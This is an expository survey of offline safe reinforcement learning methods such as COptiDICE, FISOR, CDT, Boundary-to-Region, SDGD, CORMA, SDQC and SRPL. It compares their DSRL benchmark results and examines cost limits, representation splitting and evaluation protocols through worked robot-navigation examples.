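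**COptiDICE** goes back to the linear program and its occupancy measures. It learns a weight for each recorded state and action,

$$w(s,a) = \frac{x_\pi(s,a)}{x_{\text{data}}(s,a)},$$

which is how often the new policy should visit that pair compared with how often the data contain it. The weights have to satisfy the flow constraints and keep the weighted cost within the limit, and a penalty discourages them from straying far from 1. The policy then imitates the recorded actions in proportion to their weights.

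In the junction example from earlier sections, the fast route earns 10 at a cost of 4, the slow route earns 6 at no cost, and the limit is 1. If half the recorded trips took each route, the best weights without the penalty are 0.5 for fast trips and 1.5 for slow ones. The policy then takes the fast route a quarter of the time, as in the exact solution. COptiDICE doesn't need to rate actions that nobody took, but its weights are still estimates, and a network that imitates the weighted data imperfectly can exceed the limit.

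### The DSRL benchmark

Liu and colleagues built DSRL (Datasets for Safe RL) so that researchers could compare such methods on the same data. It has 38 datasets, one per task, with about 75,000 trajectories in total. Twenty-one of the tasks come from Safety-Gymnasium, including the wheeled robot's goal task. Another 8 come from Bullet-Safety-Gym, a suite with shorter episodes, and 9 from the driving simulator MetaDrive.

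The data came from agents trained online with several safe reinforcement learning algorithms, including PID Lagrangian methods, CPO and FOCOPS, under many different cost limits. The resulting trajectories ranged from cautious to reckless. They were plotted by total reward and total cost, and some were removed from the crowded parts of the plot. The agents could break the limits freely because they were in a simulator. A company with real vehicles would probably have much less varied data.

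The benchmark scores each policy by running it in the simulator. The two scores are

$$\text{normalised reward} = \frac{R_\pi - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}, \qquad \text{normalised cost} = \frac{C_\pi}{d},$$

where $R_\pi$ and $C_\pi$ are the policy's average totals, and $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are fixed for each task. A policy counts as safe if its normalised cost is below 1. A limit of zero needs a small correction to avoid dividing by zero.

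Liu and colleagues trained each method under three limits with three random seeds, ran 20 episodes for each combination, and averaged all 180 results. This average can hide a violation. For example, a method with costs of 30, 20 and 20 under limits of 20, 40 and 80 has normalised costs of 1.5, 0.5 and 0.25. Their average is 0.75, so the method counts as safe on that task even though it exceeded the strictest limit by 50%.

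The table gives the averages for each suite and the number of tasks with an average cost below 1. BC-All imitates the whole dataset, and BC-Safe imitates only the trajectories within the limit. CDT, the Constrained Decision Transformer, takes the limit as an input.

| Method | Safe tasks, of 38 | Safety-Gymnasium: reward, cost | Bullet-Safety-Gym: reward, cost | MetaDrive: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
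| BC-Safe | 31 | 0.34, 0.75 | 0.52, 0.82 | 0.18, 0.58 |
| CDT | 21 | 0.54, 1.06 | 0.68, 1.04 | 0.42, 0.80 |
| CPQ | 20 | 0.27, 2.79 | 0.33, 1.12 | −0.06, 0.06 |
| BCQ-Lagrangian | 8 | 0.50, 3.29 | 0.74, 3.11 | 0.54, 2.05 |
| COptiDICE | 8 | 0.37, 2.65 | 0.55, 2.55 | 0.58, 2.77 |
| BC-All | 7 | 0.46, 3.03 | 0.64, 3.36 | 0.42, 2.06 |

The simplest safety method, imitating safe trajectories, was safe on far more tasks than the three methods adapted from CMDP theory. It has no critic, which suggests that bad cost estimates harmed the other methods more than unfamiliar observations did. Liu and colleagues similarly argue that underestimating the cost makes the penalty negligible and the policy unsafe, while overestimating it makes the policy too conservative. CPQ showed both problems. Its average cost was 10 to 13 times the limit when the wheeled robot had to press buttons among hazards, but in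 MetaDrive it had almost no cost and a reward slightly below the benchmark's minimum.

BC-Safe's weakness is reward. CDT earned more in all three suites, although its average cost was slightly over the limit in two of them.

Liu and colleagues also altered the datasets. When they removed the best low-cost trajectories, so that high reward always came with high cost, the policies tended to become riskier in Bullet-Safety-Gym. When they relabelled up to 10% of high-cost trajectories as having high reward and low cost, CPQ's reward collapsed and its cost rose in Safety-Gymnasium. A faulty cost sensor could mislabel real data in the same way.

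Liu and colleagues chose each method's settings by running policies in the simulator, to see the best that each method could do. An engineer who can't run the policy can't choose settings this way, so the benchmark is easier than real offline learning in this respect. The tests also use the same environments as the data, so they measure the two offline errors but not the effect of changed physics.

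### Learning which states have a safe way out

FISOR (Zheng, Li and colleagues, *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, 2024) drops the cumulative limit and requires zero violations. It therefore only has to estimate whether the robot can still avoid all future cost, not how much cost there will be.

Let $h(s)$ be positive when the robot is in a hazard and zero or negative elsewhere. The feasibility value of a state is

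$$V_h(s) = \min_\pi \max_{t \ge 0} h(s_t), \qquad s_0 = s,$$

the worst moment that lies ahead if the robot does its best to stay safe. If this is zero or below, the robot still has a safe way out. Take the robot on the wet floor, 0.3 metres from a hazard but needing 0.5 metres to stop. If it can't steer away, $V_h$ is already positive, although the robot hasn't incurred any cost yet.

FISOR learns this value using only recorded actions. For each state, it fits an estimate near the lowest value among those actions by penalising overestimates more than underestimates. In states where the agent can still stay safe, the policy copies recorded actions that keep this possible, favouring those with high reward. In other states, it copies the recorded actions that lead to the smallest violation.

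FISOR needs no multiplier and can learn feasibility separately from reward, because whether a state has a safe way out depends on the environment and not on the policy being trained. But it does not use a cost allowance, so at the junction it always takes the slow route and earns 6, whether the limit is 1 or 3. It can also misclassify states unlike any in the data.

In *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested FISOR on all 38 DSRL tasks with a cost limit of 10. It was safe on 27, including every task in Bullet-Safety-Gym and MetaDrive. But on the four Safety-Gymnasium tasks where a robot has to circle within a boundary, its average cost was 8 to 16 times the limit. FISOR's training therefore aims for zero violations but does not guarantee that the policy will achieve this, although these figures come from the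 developers of a rival method.

### When the limit changes after training

An operator may not know the right limit in advance, or may want a stricter one near a school. A policy trained for one limit generally doesn't suit another. At the junction, the best policy for a limit of 1 leaves half the permitted cost unused if the limit rises to 2, and incurs twice the permitted cost if it drops to 0.5. Every method that Liu and colleagues tested, except CDT, had to be retrained from scratch for each new limit.

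The alternative is to give the policy the limit as an extra input, $\pi(a|s,d)$. At the junction, one network could then learn the whole rule, a probability of $d/4$ for limits up to 4. Sauté RL did something similar online by adding the remaining budget to the state. Adding these inputs prepares the agent for a change in the requirement but not in the environment, because they carry no information about properties such as friction or insulin sensitivity.

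Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization (CCPO, 2023) applies the idea to online learning. It collects data under a few limits, estimates value functions for limits it hasn't tried, and trains one policy that takes any limit as an input. CCAC (2025) is an offline actor-critic method in which the policy and both critics take the limit as an input. It also learns how the states and actions in the data vary with the limit, and uses this to keep the critics' estimates conservative for unfamiliar combinations. In Chen and colleagues' test, CCAC was safe on 20 of 38 tasks, but its average cost was more than 30 times the limit when the wheeled robot had to press buttons.

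C2IQL (2025) builds on implicit Q-learning, which, like FISOR, learns values only from recorded actions. C2IQL learns cost values in the same way and gives the policy the cost limit as an input. PPO-Lagrangian uses a discounted critic but an undiscounted limit. To avoid this mismatch, C2IQL also trains a model to reconstruct the undiscounted total cost from discounted values.

The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) has no critic and treats control as predicting the next item in a sequence, using a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Before each recorded action, the sequence contains the state, the reward still to come in that trajectory (the *return-to-go*) and the cost still to come (the *cost-to-go*), with the last two computed in hindsight. The network learns which actions preceded which outcomes. After training, the operator sets the initial cost-to-go to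 the limit and chooses a target return. If the limit is 25 and the robot spends 6 steps in hazards, the cost-to-go falls to 19, so it works like Sauté RL's remaining budget.

The reward and cost targets may be impossible to meet together. No trip through the junction ever earned a reward of 10 at zero cost, so a network given those targets has to extrapolate, and its actions may pursue the reward target without keeping to the cost target. Even the optimal averages, a reward of 7 and a cost of 1, don't match any single trip.

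### Treating the limit as a ceiling

CDT also treats reward and cost alike, as outcomes to reproduce. Su, Peng and colleagues (2025) object to this in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* because more reward is always better, whereas cost only has to stay within the limit and the agent has no reason to reach it. If the operator enters a cost-to-go of 25, CDT imitates trajectories with a cost near 25. The dataset may contain few of these, and small errors near the limit become violations.

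Their method, Boundary-to-Region, first deletes every trajectory whose cost exceeds the limit. It then raises the cost-to-go of the others so that they all start at the limit:

$$\hat C_t' = \hat C_t + \big(d - C(\tau)\big),$$

where $\hat C_t$ is the original cost-to-go at step $t$ and $C(\tau)$ is the trajectory's total cost. With a limit of 25, a trajectory with a total cost of 10 now starts at 25 and ends at 15. The network learns to associate "25 allowed" with every kind of safe behaviour in the data, including trajectories with hardly any cost.

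Filtering changes the problem slightly, because it requires every trajectory, not just the average, to be within the limit. With a limit of 1, the robot at the junction always goes slow. The filter can also keep trajectories that were within the limit only by luck. Suppose a short cut puts the robot in a hazard for 60 steps half the time and is harmless otherwise. With a limit of 25, the filter keeps only the harmless trips, which have high reward and no cost. A robot that learns from them to take the short cut has an expected cost of 30.

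Su and colleagues prove a safety guarantee that assumes the network's implicit cost predictions are accurate. Lucky data would violate this assumption, and they acknowledge that highly unfamiliar states can too. Let $\sigma$ be the largest expected prediction error per step, $H$ the number of steps, $d$ the cost limit and $\delta$ a safety margin. The theorem bounds the expected cost by $d - (\delta - \sigma H)$, but the printed assumption only keeps the planned cost $\delta/2$ below the limit. With $d = 25$, $\delta = 10$ and $\sigma H = 8$, the planned cost can be 20 and the real cost 28, above the theorem's bound of 23. Their bound on the probability of a violation is also weak for long episodes. With 1,000 steps, a cost of up to 1 per step, perfect predictions and a margin equal to the whole limit of 25, it guarantees safety in only about 27% of episodes.

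The experimental results are better than this theory suggests. Under the DSRL protocol of three limits and three seeds, Boundary-to-Region was safe on 35 of 38 tasks. Two of the three failures were on the wheeled robot's circling tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, where the method's average cost was about twice the limit. BC-Safe, which uses the same filter without the cost-to-go, was safe on 31 tasks. In Safety-Gymnasium, Boundary-to-Region had an average reward of 0.42 and BC-Safe 0.34, at almost the same cost. The filter alone therefore accounts for much of the safety, and the rest of the method mainly increases reward.

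The published algorithm for Boundary-to-Region filters and relabels the data for one given limit, so a new limit requires a new training set. Chen and colleagues nevertheless list the method among those that adapt to new limits without retraining.

### Safe Decoupled Guidance Diffusion

Chen and colleagues' own method, Safe Decoupled Guidance Diffusion (SDGD), does use one trained model for many limits. It generates a whole sequence of future states and actions at once, executes the first few steps, then plans again. They argue that generating the steps together avoids the build-up of errors in methods that predict one step at a time. The generator is a *diffusion model*, which learns to turn random noise into realistic data by removing a little noise at a time.

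SDGD aims to sample plans $\tau$ from the distribution

$$p(\tau \mid d) \;\propto\; p_{\text{data}}(\tau)\;\mathbf{1}[C(\tau) \le d]\;\exp\big(\beta R(\tau)\big).$$

The first factor favours plans that resemble the data, the second rules out plans that exceed the limit, and the third favours plans with higher reward. $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference for reward. Like the filter in Boundary-to-Region, the second factor applies the limit to each plan rather than to the average across plans.

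Reward and cost enter the sampling in different ways. The model learns to remove noise both with the limit as an input and without it. If $g_d$ and $g_\varnothing$ are the resulting directions of change, each sampling step follows

$$(1+w)\,g_d - w\,g_\varnothing + \beta\,\nabla R(\tau).$$

The first two terms apply classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the difference that the limit makes. The last term pushes the plan towards higher predicted reward. Earlier diffusion planners also pushed plans towards lower predicted cost, but Chen and colleagues found that cost predictions for half-finished, noisy plans correlated poorly with the true cost.

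Seeking high reward can still lead a plan into hazards, because the trajectories with the highest reward in the data often have high costs. SDGD therefore penalises early costs in the data used to train its reward predictor. If a trajectory has any cost in its opening steps, which the robot would execute before replanning, SDGD subtracts enough from its reward to rank it below every trajectory without such a cost. The penalty applies even when the limit would allow the cost, so it may make SDGD more cautious than a loose limit requires.

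SDGD was safe on 36 of the 38 tasks. It failed on Safety-Gymnasium's first circling task with Point, where its cost was 2.7 times the limit, and on Bullet-Safety-Gym's circling task with a drone, where its cost was 4.6 times the limit. Its average reward was 0.33, slightly below FISOR's 0.35, and its average normalised cost was 0.70, against FISOR's 1.90.

The score of 36 doesn't show that SDGD is safer than Boundary-to-Region with its 35, because the protocols differ. The DSRL protocol averages over limits of 20, 40 and 80 in Safety-Gymnasium and 10, 20 and 40 elsewhere. Chen and colleagues used a single limit of 10 everywhere. Methods that appear in both sets of results did worse under the single limit:

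| Method | Safe tasks, DSRL protocol | Safe tasks, single limit of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | 21 | 16 |
| CPQ | 20 | 14 |
| COptiDICE | 8 | 2 |
| Boundary-to-Region | 35 | not tested |
| BC-Safe | 31 | not tested |
| FISOR | not tested | 27 |
| SDGD | not tested | 36 |

The stricter limit makes SDGD's result more impressive, but the comparison lacks BC-Safe, the simple baseline that did so well under the original protocol.

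Other experiments tested whether one model could follow a changing limit. On four tasks, SDGD stayed within limits of 10, 20 and 30 without retraining and generally earned more reward as the limit loosened. In another test, the limit rose from 1 to 3 to 10 during an episode, and SDGD adjusted each time. A limit that tightens partway through an episode is harder to meet, because the robot may already have exceeded it.

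Chen and colleagues also swapped the two mechanisms, so that the model took a reward target as an input and followed a gradient to reduce cost. This version exceeded the cost limit on all five tasks tested, with costs from 1.1 to 9.4 times the limit. It still handled reward and cost separately, so the experiment shows that separating them is not enough and that the choice of mechanism for each matters. SDGD is also slow, making about two decisions per second on a workstation graphics card.

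### Several limits at once

A delivery robot may have separate limits on collisions, driving too fast, and driving so slowly that it blocks the way. If an operator can change each one, the training data can't cover every combination. *CORMA* (Ni, You and colleagues, 2026) tested CDT with one cost-to-go for each limit and found that it often broke at least one limit when the combination was new.

They blame the target return. A return that is realistic under the collision limit alone may be impossible under the speed limits. CORMA therefore trains a separate predictor, called an expert, for each limit. The expert for collisions learns from the half of the trajectories with the fewest collisions, and from the best-rewarded fifth of those. Each expert predicts a range of achievable returns, with a mean $\mu_i$ and a variance $\sigma_i^2$. Another network, the router, looks at the state and the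 remaining budgets and assigns each expert a weight $\alpha_i$. The combined target has the mean

$$\mu = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\,\mu_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i \alpha_i/\sigma_i^2}.$$

A final network takes this target, the state and all the remaining budgets, and chooses the action. It uses Mamba, a sequence model whose computation grows more slowly with input length than a transformer's. In Ni and colleagues' tests, CORMA took 5 milliseconds per decision, compared with 8 for CDT.

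The formula takes a weighted average of the predictions rather than the lowest one. Suppose the collision expert predicts a return of 10 with a variance of 1, and the speed expert predicts 6 with a variance of 4. With equal router weights the target is 9.2, well above what the speed limit allows, because the collision expert's prediction has the lower variance. If the router gives the speed expert 90% of the weight, the target is still 7.2. Keeping to the strictest limit therefore depends on the router and on how the action network responds to the remaining budgets.

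Ni and colleagues adapted tasks from Bullet-Safety-Gym and Safety-Gymnasium and scored each policy by its worst normalised cost, so breaking one limit counts as a failure. The next table shows averages over nine tasks with three limits each, in combinations that did not appear in training. CORDT is CORMA with a transformer in place of Mamba. Reward in the table is on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | Tasks with all limits met, of 9 | Average reward | Average worst cost |
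|---|---|---|---|
| CORMA | 9 | 82.4 | 0.97 |
| CORDT | 3 | 81.9 | 1.20 |
| CORMA without experts or router | 2 | 82.1 | 1.48 |
| CDT with several limits | 0 | 85.2 | 1.85 |

However, the new combinations differed from the nearest combination in training by at most 5%, measured as the root mean square of the relative changes. If all three limits move together, a limit of 25 becomes at least 23.75, so a policy that ignored the new limits but kept 5% below the old ones would still pass. Ni and colleagues tried changes of up to 15% on one task, in which a drone flies in circles, and report that CORMA stayed within every limit there too. Neither test covers changes as large as halving one limit and doubling another.

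CORMA was also less reliable on familiar combinations than the nine successes suggest. It met every limit in 26 of 30 such cases. The four failures all involved three limits, and costs were up to 9% over the limit. The results for new combinations give one average per task, which can hide failures of that size.

A harder test left out every trajectory that met all the target limits at once, so the agent had to combine parts of different trajectories, such as careful steering from one and steady speed from another. CORMA met the limits on all 12 tasks and CDT on one.

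Comparing versions of the method gives some support for handling the limits separately. When Ni and colleagues replaced the experts with a single predictor that took all the limits as input, that version broke at least one limit on each of the ten tasks in their main comparison. Training all the parts together, rather than separately, raised the average worst cost on four tasks from 0.94 to 2.48. But the separation applies only to predicting the return, and the network that chooses the action still takes the whole observation as input.

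## Splitting the observation into a reward part and a cost part

An agent can separate reward from cost earlier than CORMA does, by splitting the observation itself. *Q-Supervised Contrastive Representation* (Yang, Xu and Zhang, 2025) introduces an offline method that does this, called SDQC (State Decoupling with Q-supervised Contrastive representation). SDQC converts each observation into two learned *representations*, one for reward and one for cost. Each is a list of numbers that keeps only some of the information in the observation, and the agent bases its decisions on the two lists. Yang and colleagues claim that this improves generalisation to unfamiliar observations.

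### Familiar parts in new combinations

The case for splitting starts from the many ways in which reward-related and cost-related conditions can combine. Suppose the goal can be in any of 100 positions and the hazards can form any of 100 layouts, which makes 10,000 possible floors. A dataset of 1,000 floors covers at most a tenth of them. But if the floors are drawn at random, there is a better than 99% chance that every goal position and every hazard layout appears in the data. A new floor is then usually a new combination of a goal position and a hazard layout that the data already contains separately.

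In a lookup table with one entry per floor, at least nine in ten entries would be empty. Two tables, one for goal positions and one for hazard layouts, would need only 200 entries, and each entry would have about ten examples. SDQC aims to reduce the number of cases to learn in the same way.

A neural network interpolates between examples, however, so a new combination won't necessarily cause a mistake. Ray and colleagues trained Safety Gym policies with a new layout in every episode, and the Lagrangian ones still stayed close to the cost limit on average. The argument that new combinations cause mistakes is stronger for offline training, where the agent can't correct a wrong guess by trying it.

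Splitting the observation also depends on the data. If a hazard layout always occurs with the same goal position, we can't tell from the recordings which of the two made an action costly. In the random dataset, each layout occurs with about ten different goals, which is enough to tell their effects apart. Recordings from a single warehouse, where the shelves and the loading bay never move, might not be enough.

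In Safety Gym, a designer could make the split by hand because the goal and hazard lidar readings have separate places in the sensor vector. One network could take the goal readings, another could take the hazard readings, and both could take the motion readings. A learned split is more useful for camera images, where no fixed set of pixels belongs to the hazards.

### Grouping observations by their values

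"Q-supervised" means that estimates of the action-value function $Q$ determine which observations count as similar. *Contrastive* training then compares observations in pairs, moving the representations of similar ones closer together and those of dissimilar ones further apart. Comparing reward values and comparing cost values produce different groupings.

The table shows four invented observations and two actions, driving forward and turning left. The reward values don't account for the hazards, and the cost values are the expected number of hazard steps.

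| Observation | Goal | Hazard | Reward value: forward, left | Cost value: forward, left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ahead | ahead | 5, 3 | 4, 0 |
| B | ahead | none nearby | 5, 3 | 0, 0 |
| C | left | ahead | 2, 5 | 4, 0 |
| D | left | none nearby | 2, 5 | 0, 0 |

Grouping by reward value puts A with B and C with D, while grouping by cost value puts A with C and B with D. Even if D never occurs in the data, the agent can learn from C what a goal on the left is worth, and from B that nothing nearby is dangerous. If the networks group D with C for reward and with B for cost, the agent has all the information it needs to turn left.

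Doan, Le and Ta (2025), in *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning*, use a contrastive loss for a simpler grouping, into safe and unsafe states. A state counts as unsafe if it is itself a violation or if some action there could lead directly to one. For two observations $o_i$ and $o_j$ and an encoder network $f$, the loss is

$$\begin{cases} \|f(o_i)-f(o_j)\|^2 & \text{if both are safe or both are unsafe,} \\ \max\big(0,\;\alpha-\|f(o_i)-f(o_j)\|^2\big) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

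The paper sets $\alpha = 10$. Two safe observations at a squared distance of 4 give a loss of 4, and training pulls them together. A safe and an unsafe observation at the same distance give a loss of 6, and training pushes them apart until the squared distance reaches 10. Supervision by $Q$ compares values instead of using the two labels, so it can also distinguish a mild hazard from a severe one.

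Doan and colleagues also train their encoder to reconstruct the original image, with a weight of 100 on the reconstruction loss and 0.01 on the contrastive loss. Reconstruction encourages the encoder to keep everything in the image, including the goal, which has no bearing on safety. Their agent uses the encoding to decide when to check an action for danger, and they report better exploration in three small grid worlds with lava. SDQC relies on the opposite effect, since its representations are supposed to discard any information the values don't require.

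*Value Explicit Pretraining for Learning Transferable Representations* (Lekkala, Bao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to SDQC by relating states from different tasks through their estimated values. These are Monte Carlo estimates, calculated from the rewards that followed in each recording, so they reflect the behaviour of whoever made the recording. A representation meant to preserve the *optimal* policy needs the values of the best behaviour, which are harder to learn from imperfect data.

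Even when both representations are good, the benefit of splitting depends on how much they merge observations and how the agent combines them to choose an action. If each representation can still take 100 distinct forms, there are again 10,000 pairs, and a policy network that takes both as input faces the original problem. Merging observations into five reward groups and four cost groups leaves only 20 pairs, so 1,000 samples give an average of 50 for each. The agent could also avoid learning every pair separately by using a fixed rule, such as choosing the action with the highest reward value among those with a cost value of zero.

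### Bisimulation and coarser groups

Merging is safe only if the merged observations call for the same decisions. *Bisimulation* is a strict test for this. Two states $s_1$ and $s_2$ are bisimilar if, for every action $a$ and every group $G$ of bisimilar states,

$$R(s_1,a) = R(s_2,a) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{s'\in G} P(s'|s_1,a) = \sum_{s'\in G} P(s'|s_2,a).$$

From both states, each action must give the same immediate reward and have the same probability of leading to each group. Replacing $R$ with $C$ gives the condition for cost.

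Researchers often replace the yes-or-no test with a measure of similarity. *Stable Offline Value Function Learning with Bisimulation-based Representations* (2024) describes a measure for a given policy that compares immediate rewards and the state-action pairs the policy visits next. Yang and colleagues object that methods such as bisimulation typically require estimating a model of the environment, because the comparison depends on where actions lead.

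*Q-based abstraction* compares only the values. It merges two states if

$$Q^*(s_1,a) = Q^*(s_2,a) \quad \text{for every action } a,$$

where $Q^*$ is the action-value function of the best policy. Bisimilar states always pass this test, because every course of action produces the same rewards with the same probabilities from both. The reverse does not hold, so Q-based groups are at least as large as bisimulation groups and often larger.

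The following example shows the difference, with a discount of 0.9. In both rooms, stopping ends the episode with no reward.

| State | What driving on earns | Value of driving on | Value of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near room | 9 immediately, then the episode ends | 9 | 0 |
| Far room | nothing now and 10 at the next step, then the episode ends | 9 | 0 |

Bisimulation puts the rooms in separate groups because their immediate rewards differ. Q-based abstraction merges them, and the robot can still act optimally because driving on is best in both. In general, the best action in an ordinary MDP is the one with the highest $Q^*$, so an agent that is given only the group can still choose the best action. Yang and colleagues prove that their Q-supervised method produces a coarser representation than the classical methods while preserving the optimal policy, and they attribute its better generalisation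 to this coarseness.

AIhub's *which mutual information representation learning objectives are sufficient for control* (2022) uses a related criterion. A representation is sufficient if it can represent the optimal $Q$-function, and if the task is not known in advance, it must do so for every possible reward function. SDQC learns from data with a known reward, so it can discard much more information, but a new task may depend on what it discarded. For example, the near and far rooms would need separate representations if a new task rewarded only quick arrivals.

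A cost representation can also discard information that matters for safety. Suppose one hazard always delays the robot by a few steps, while another is usually harmless but occasionally causes a long stall. If their expected costs are equal, Q-based abstraction can merge them. This does no harm when the constraint limits the expected total cost, but the robot needs to tell the hazards apart when the constraint limits cost in the worst tenth of episodes.

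The values also have to be accurate. If an offline critic underestimates the cost of driving at full speed towards a hazard, representations trained on that estimate would group the observation with those of mild hazards. A policy network that takes only the representations as input could not tell them apart, whereas one that receives the full observation still has the information needed to correct the mistake.

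### Almost no violations

Yang and colleagues report that SDQC has almost no violations in more than half of the DSRL benchmark's tasks, compared with a quarter for the state-of-the-art algorithm. Having almost no violations is a much stricter standard than the benchmark's own, which a robot can meet while averaging 19 hazard steps under a limit of 20. SDQC's result therefore can't be compared directly with the 35 successes that Su and colleagues reported for Boundary-to-Region.

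Near-zero violations fit the aim of avoiding all cost, as in FISOR, better than the aim of staying within a cumulative limit. If a limit allows 20 hazard steps and those steps bring more reward, reducing them to zero would lower the reward. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states the goal of using as much cost as possible without exceeding the limit. At the junction with a limit of 1, a perfect method of this kind would incur a cost in a quarter of its episodes.

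A count of tasks with almost no violations would treat using a cost allowance as a failure. Part of SDQC's lead could therefore come from its objective, especially over Lagrangian methods and others designed to use that allowance. An advantage over FISOR would be more informative, because FISOR is also designed for zero violations and learns feasibility separately from reward. Even then, the two methods could differ in their critics or policy networks as well as their representations.

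The choice of measure can also obscure the objective in the other direction. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) trains its method, FOCAL, with information about which individual states are safe, but follows the DSRL protocol and evaluates it by average cost, with limits of 10 in Safety-Gymnasium and 5 in the other two suites. The paper therefore presents its results as evidence about average cost, not about safety at every state.

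FOCAL's evaluation uses only 60 episodes, 20 for each of three training runs, so a result of zero violations can't rule out rare ones. The same is true of Sauté RL's 100 test trajectories. A robot can also avoid all violations by standing still, so the violation count means little without the reward.

An experiment could isolate the effect of splitting by changing only the input to the policy and keeping the data, objective and critics the same. One version would use the whole observation, another a split made by hand, and a third the learned split. Matching the size of the representations would also help, because a smaller one might generalise better even if it mixed reward and cost. If the hand-made split did as well as the learned one, contrastive training would add little on lidar tasks.

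Other methods address the same conflict without splitting the observation. *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (2025) adjusts the reward and cost gradients when they conflict, and keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour. Any improvement from this method would not come from recognising new combinations.

### What an unseen environment can change

The lay summary of *Q-Supervised Contrastive Representation* also reports that SDQC handles unseen environments better than existing algorithms. How far that supports the combination argument depends on what is new about the environment:

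| Change | Example | Expected benefit of splitting |
|---|---|---|
| New combination | a familiar goal position with a familiar hazard layout | large, if each representation ignores the irrelevant part |
| New part | a hazard layout unlike any in the data | uncertain, because the cost network may misplace it |
| New physics | a wet floor that looks dry | none until the sensors register a difference |

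The last row follows because an encoder maps identical sensor readings to identical representations. A history of observations might reveal a hidden property such as friction or insulin sensitivity, but it would do so whether or not the agent splits the history.

A good test of the combination argument would hold out some pairs of goal and hazard layout, while still including every goal and every layout in training as part of other pairs. If SDQC improved most on the held-out pairs, that would support the proposed mechanism. If it improved just as much on familiar pairs, that would suggest SDQC is a better algorithm overall.

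### A goal behind a U-shaped row of hazards

In the table of observations A to D, reward values are assumed not to depend on hazards. This is reasonable when the robot can drive through a hazard without losing reward and the value describes a robot that ignores cost. But the deployed robot is supposed to avoid hazards, so its best route to the goal can depend on where they are.

Suppose a robot on a grid is between the arms of a U of hazards, and the goal is just beyond the closed end. The straight route takes three moves and crosses one hazard square. The robot can also leave through the open end and go round either arm, one long and one short, without any cost.

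| Route to the goal | Left arm long | Right arm long |
|---|---|---|
| Straight through the hazard | 3 moves | 3 moves |
| Round the left side | 19 moves | 9 moves |
| Round the right side | 9 moves | 19 moves |

The safe robot should go right on one floor and left on the other. A reward value that ignores hazards is the same on both floors, because the goal is three moves away in both. After any single move, the lowest possible future cost is zero on both floors, because the robot is not yet next to the closed end and can still back out. Representations based only on these values therefore do not distinguish the two floors. If the floors were equally common, a policy that always goes right would take 14 moves on average, compared with 9 for a policy that could tell them apart.

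The rule of choosing the zero-cost action with the highest reward value does even worse. The robot moves forward to the closed end, where another move forward would enter the hazard. It then steps aside or back, further from the goal, and the rule sends it forward again. The robot repeats this until the episode ends, with no violations and no reward for reaching the goal.

A designer could fix this by defining the reward values for a robot that avoids hazards. Going right would then have the higher value on the first floor and going left on the second, so the reward representation would distinguish the two floors. But the reward values would now depend on both the goal and the hazards. With 100 goal positions and 100 layouts, the reward half would again have up to 10,000 combinations to learn. Merging combinations by value could still reduce that number, because many require the same detour,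 but the two halves would no longer be independent.

The cost part of the observation is easier to separate when the aim is zero violations than when the limit is on cumulative cost. Whether the robot can still avoid a violation depends on its motion and the hazards, regardless of where the goal is. Under a cumulative limit, the cost values also depend on how the robot will behave, and therefore on the goal. A robot whose goal is behind a hazard has a higher expected cost than one whose goal is on the near side, even if their positions and the hazards are identical.

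These dependencies may matter little on floors where hazards are isolated circles and every detour is short. They would matter more in a building with long rows of obstacles, or in diabetes treatment, where reward and cost both depend on blood glucose. Good results on scattered hazards are therefore weak evidence about those cases.

### Adding a safety forecast to the whole observation

A policy can also receive a representation of danger alongside the original observation. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) train a network to predict how soon the agent will enter an unsafe state, then add the prediction to the policy's input. Their framework, SRPL, works with existing algorithms that learn online. Because the policy still has the goal and hazard readings, it can in principle find the right way round a U-shaped row of hazards.

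The prediction comes from a *steps-to-cost* model. At the end of each episode, SRPL labels every state with the number of actions the agent took before reaching an unsafe state. If the robot enters a hazard at step 12, the state at step 9 gets the label 3. States in an episode without any unsafe state get the highest label, which marks them as safe within a fixed horizon much shorter than the episode. The model learns a probability for each possible label by maximising the probability it assigns to the recorded ones:

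$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{H_s} \mathbf{1}[\delta(s)=t]\,\log \mathfrak{S}_t(s).$$

Here $\delta(s)$ is the label of state $s$, $\mathfrak{S}_t(s)$ is the predicted probability of label $t$, and $H_s$ is the horizon. SRPL divides the horizon into bins to keep the input short.

The distribution of steps to a hazard contains information that the average omits. Suppose one state leads to a hazard after one step half the time and after nine steps otherwise, while another always leads there after five. Both average five steps, but only the first needs immediate attention, because the hazard may be one step away. SRPL gives the policy the distribution, so the policy receives different inputs for the two states.

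Mani and colleagues motivate the method with a grid world in which an agent must reach a goal without entering water. The agent sees an image of the whole grid, which has one of four layouts. They trained a standard deep Q-network with and without an extra input giving the distance to the nearest water. Without this input, the agent learned low values for almost everything, moved back and forth between two or three squares, and often failed to reach the goal. The agent that received the distance distinguished risky squares from safer ones, explored more of the grid and learned an optimal policy.

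The distance to water was already implicit in the image, so the extra number only made that information easier to use. The result supports the idea that a network can have all the relevant inputs and still fail to learn to recognise danger. It doesn't show that the network needs two separate inputs, because the successful agent also had the whole image. The penalty for entering water was also part of the reward, so the experiment doesn't test a CMDP method with its own cost critic.

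Mani and colleagues gave several safe reinforcement learning algorithms a learned prediction of how many steps remain before the next cost. Their main experiments used a robotic hand turning a pen, a simulated car in traffic, and Safety Gym's Point robot in two tasks, with five seeds for each algorithm. They report that the algorithms with these predictions were consistently safer during training and needed less experience than the originals.

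They also tested whether the safety representation transfers between tasks. They trained the steps-to-cost model on PointButton1, where the robot must press the right buttons among static hazards and moving objects, and then used it on PointGoal1, where the robot must reach a goal among hazards. In one version they froze the model and trained a policy on the new task. In another they transferred both the policy and the model and kept training them. They adjusted the observations so that both tasks had the same number of inputs.

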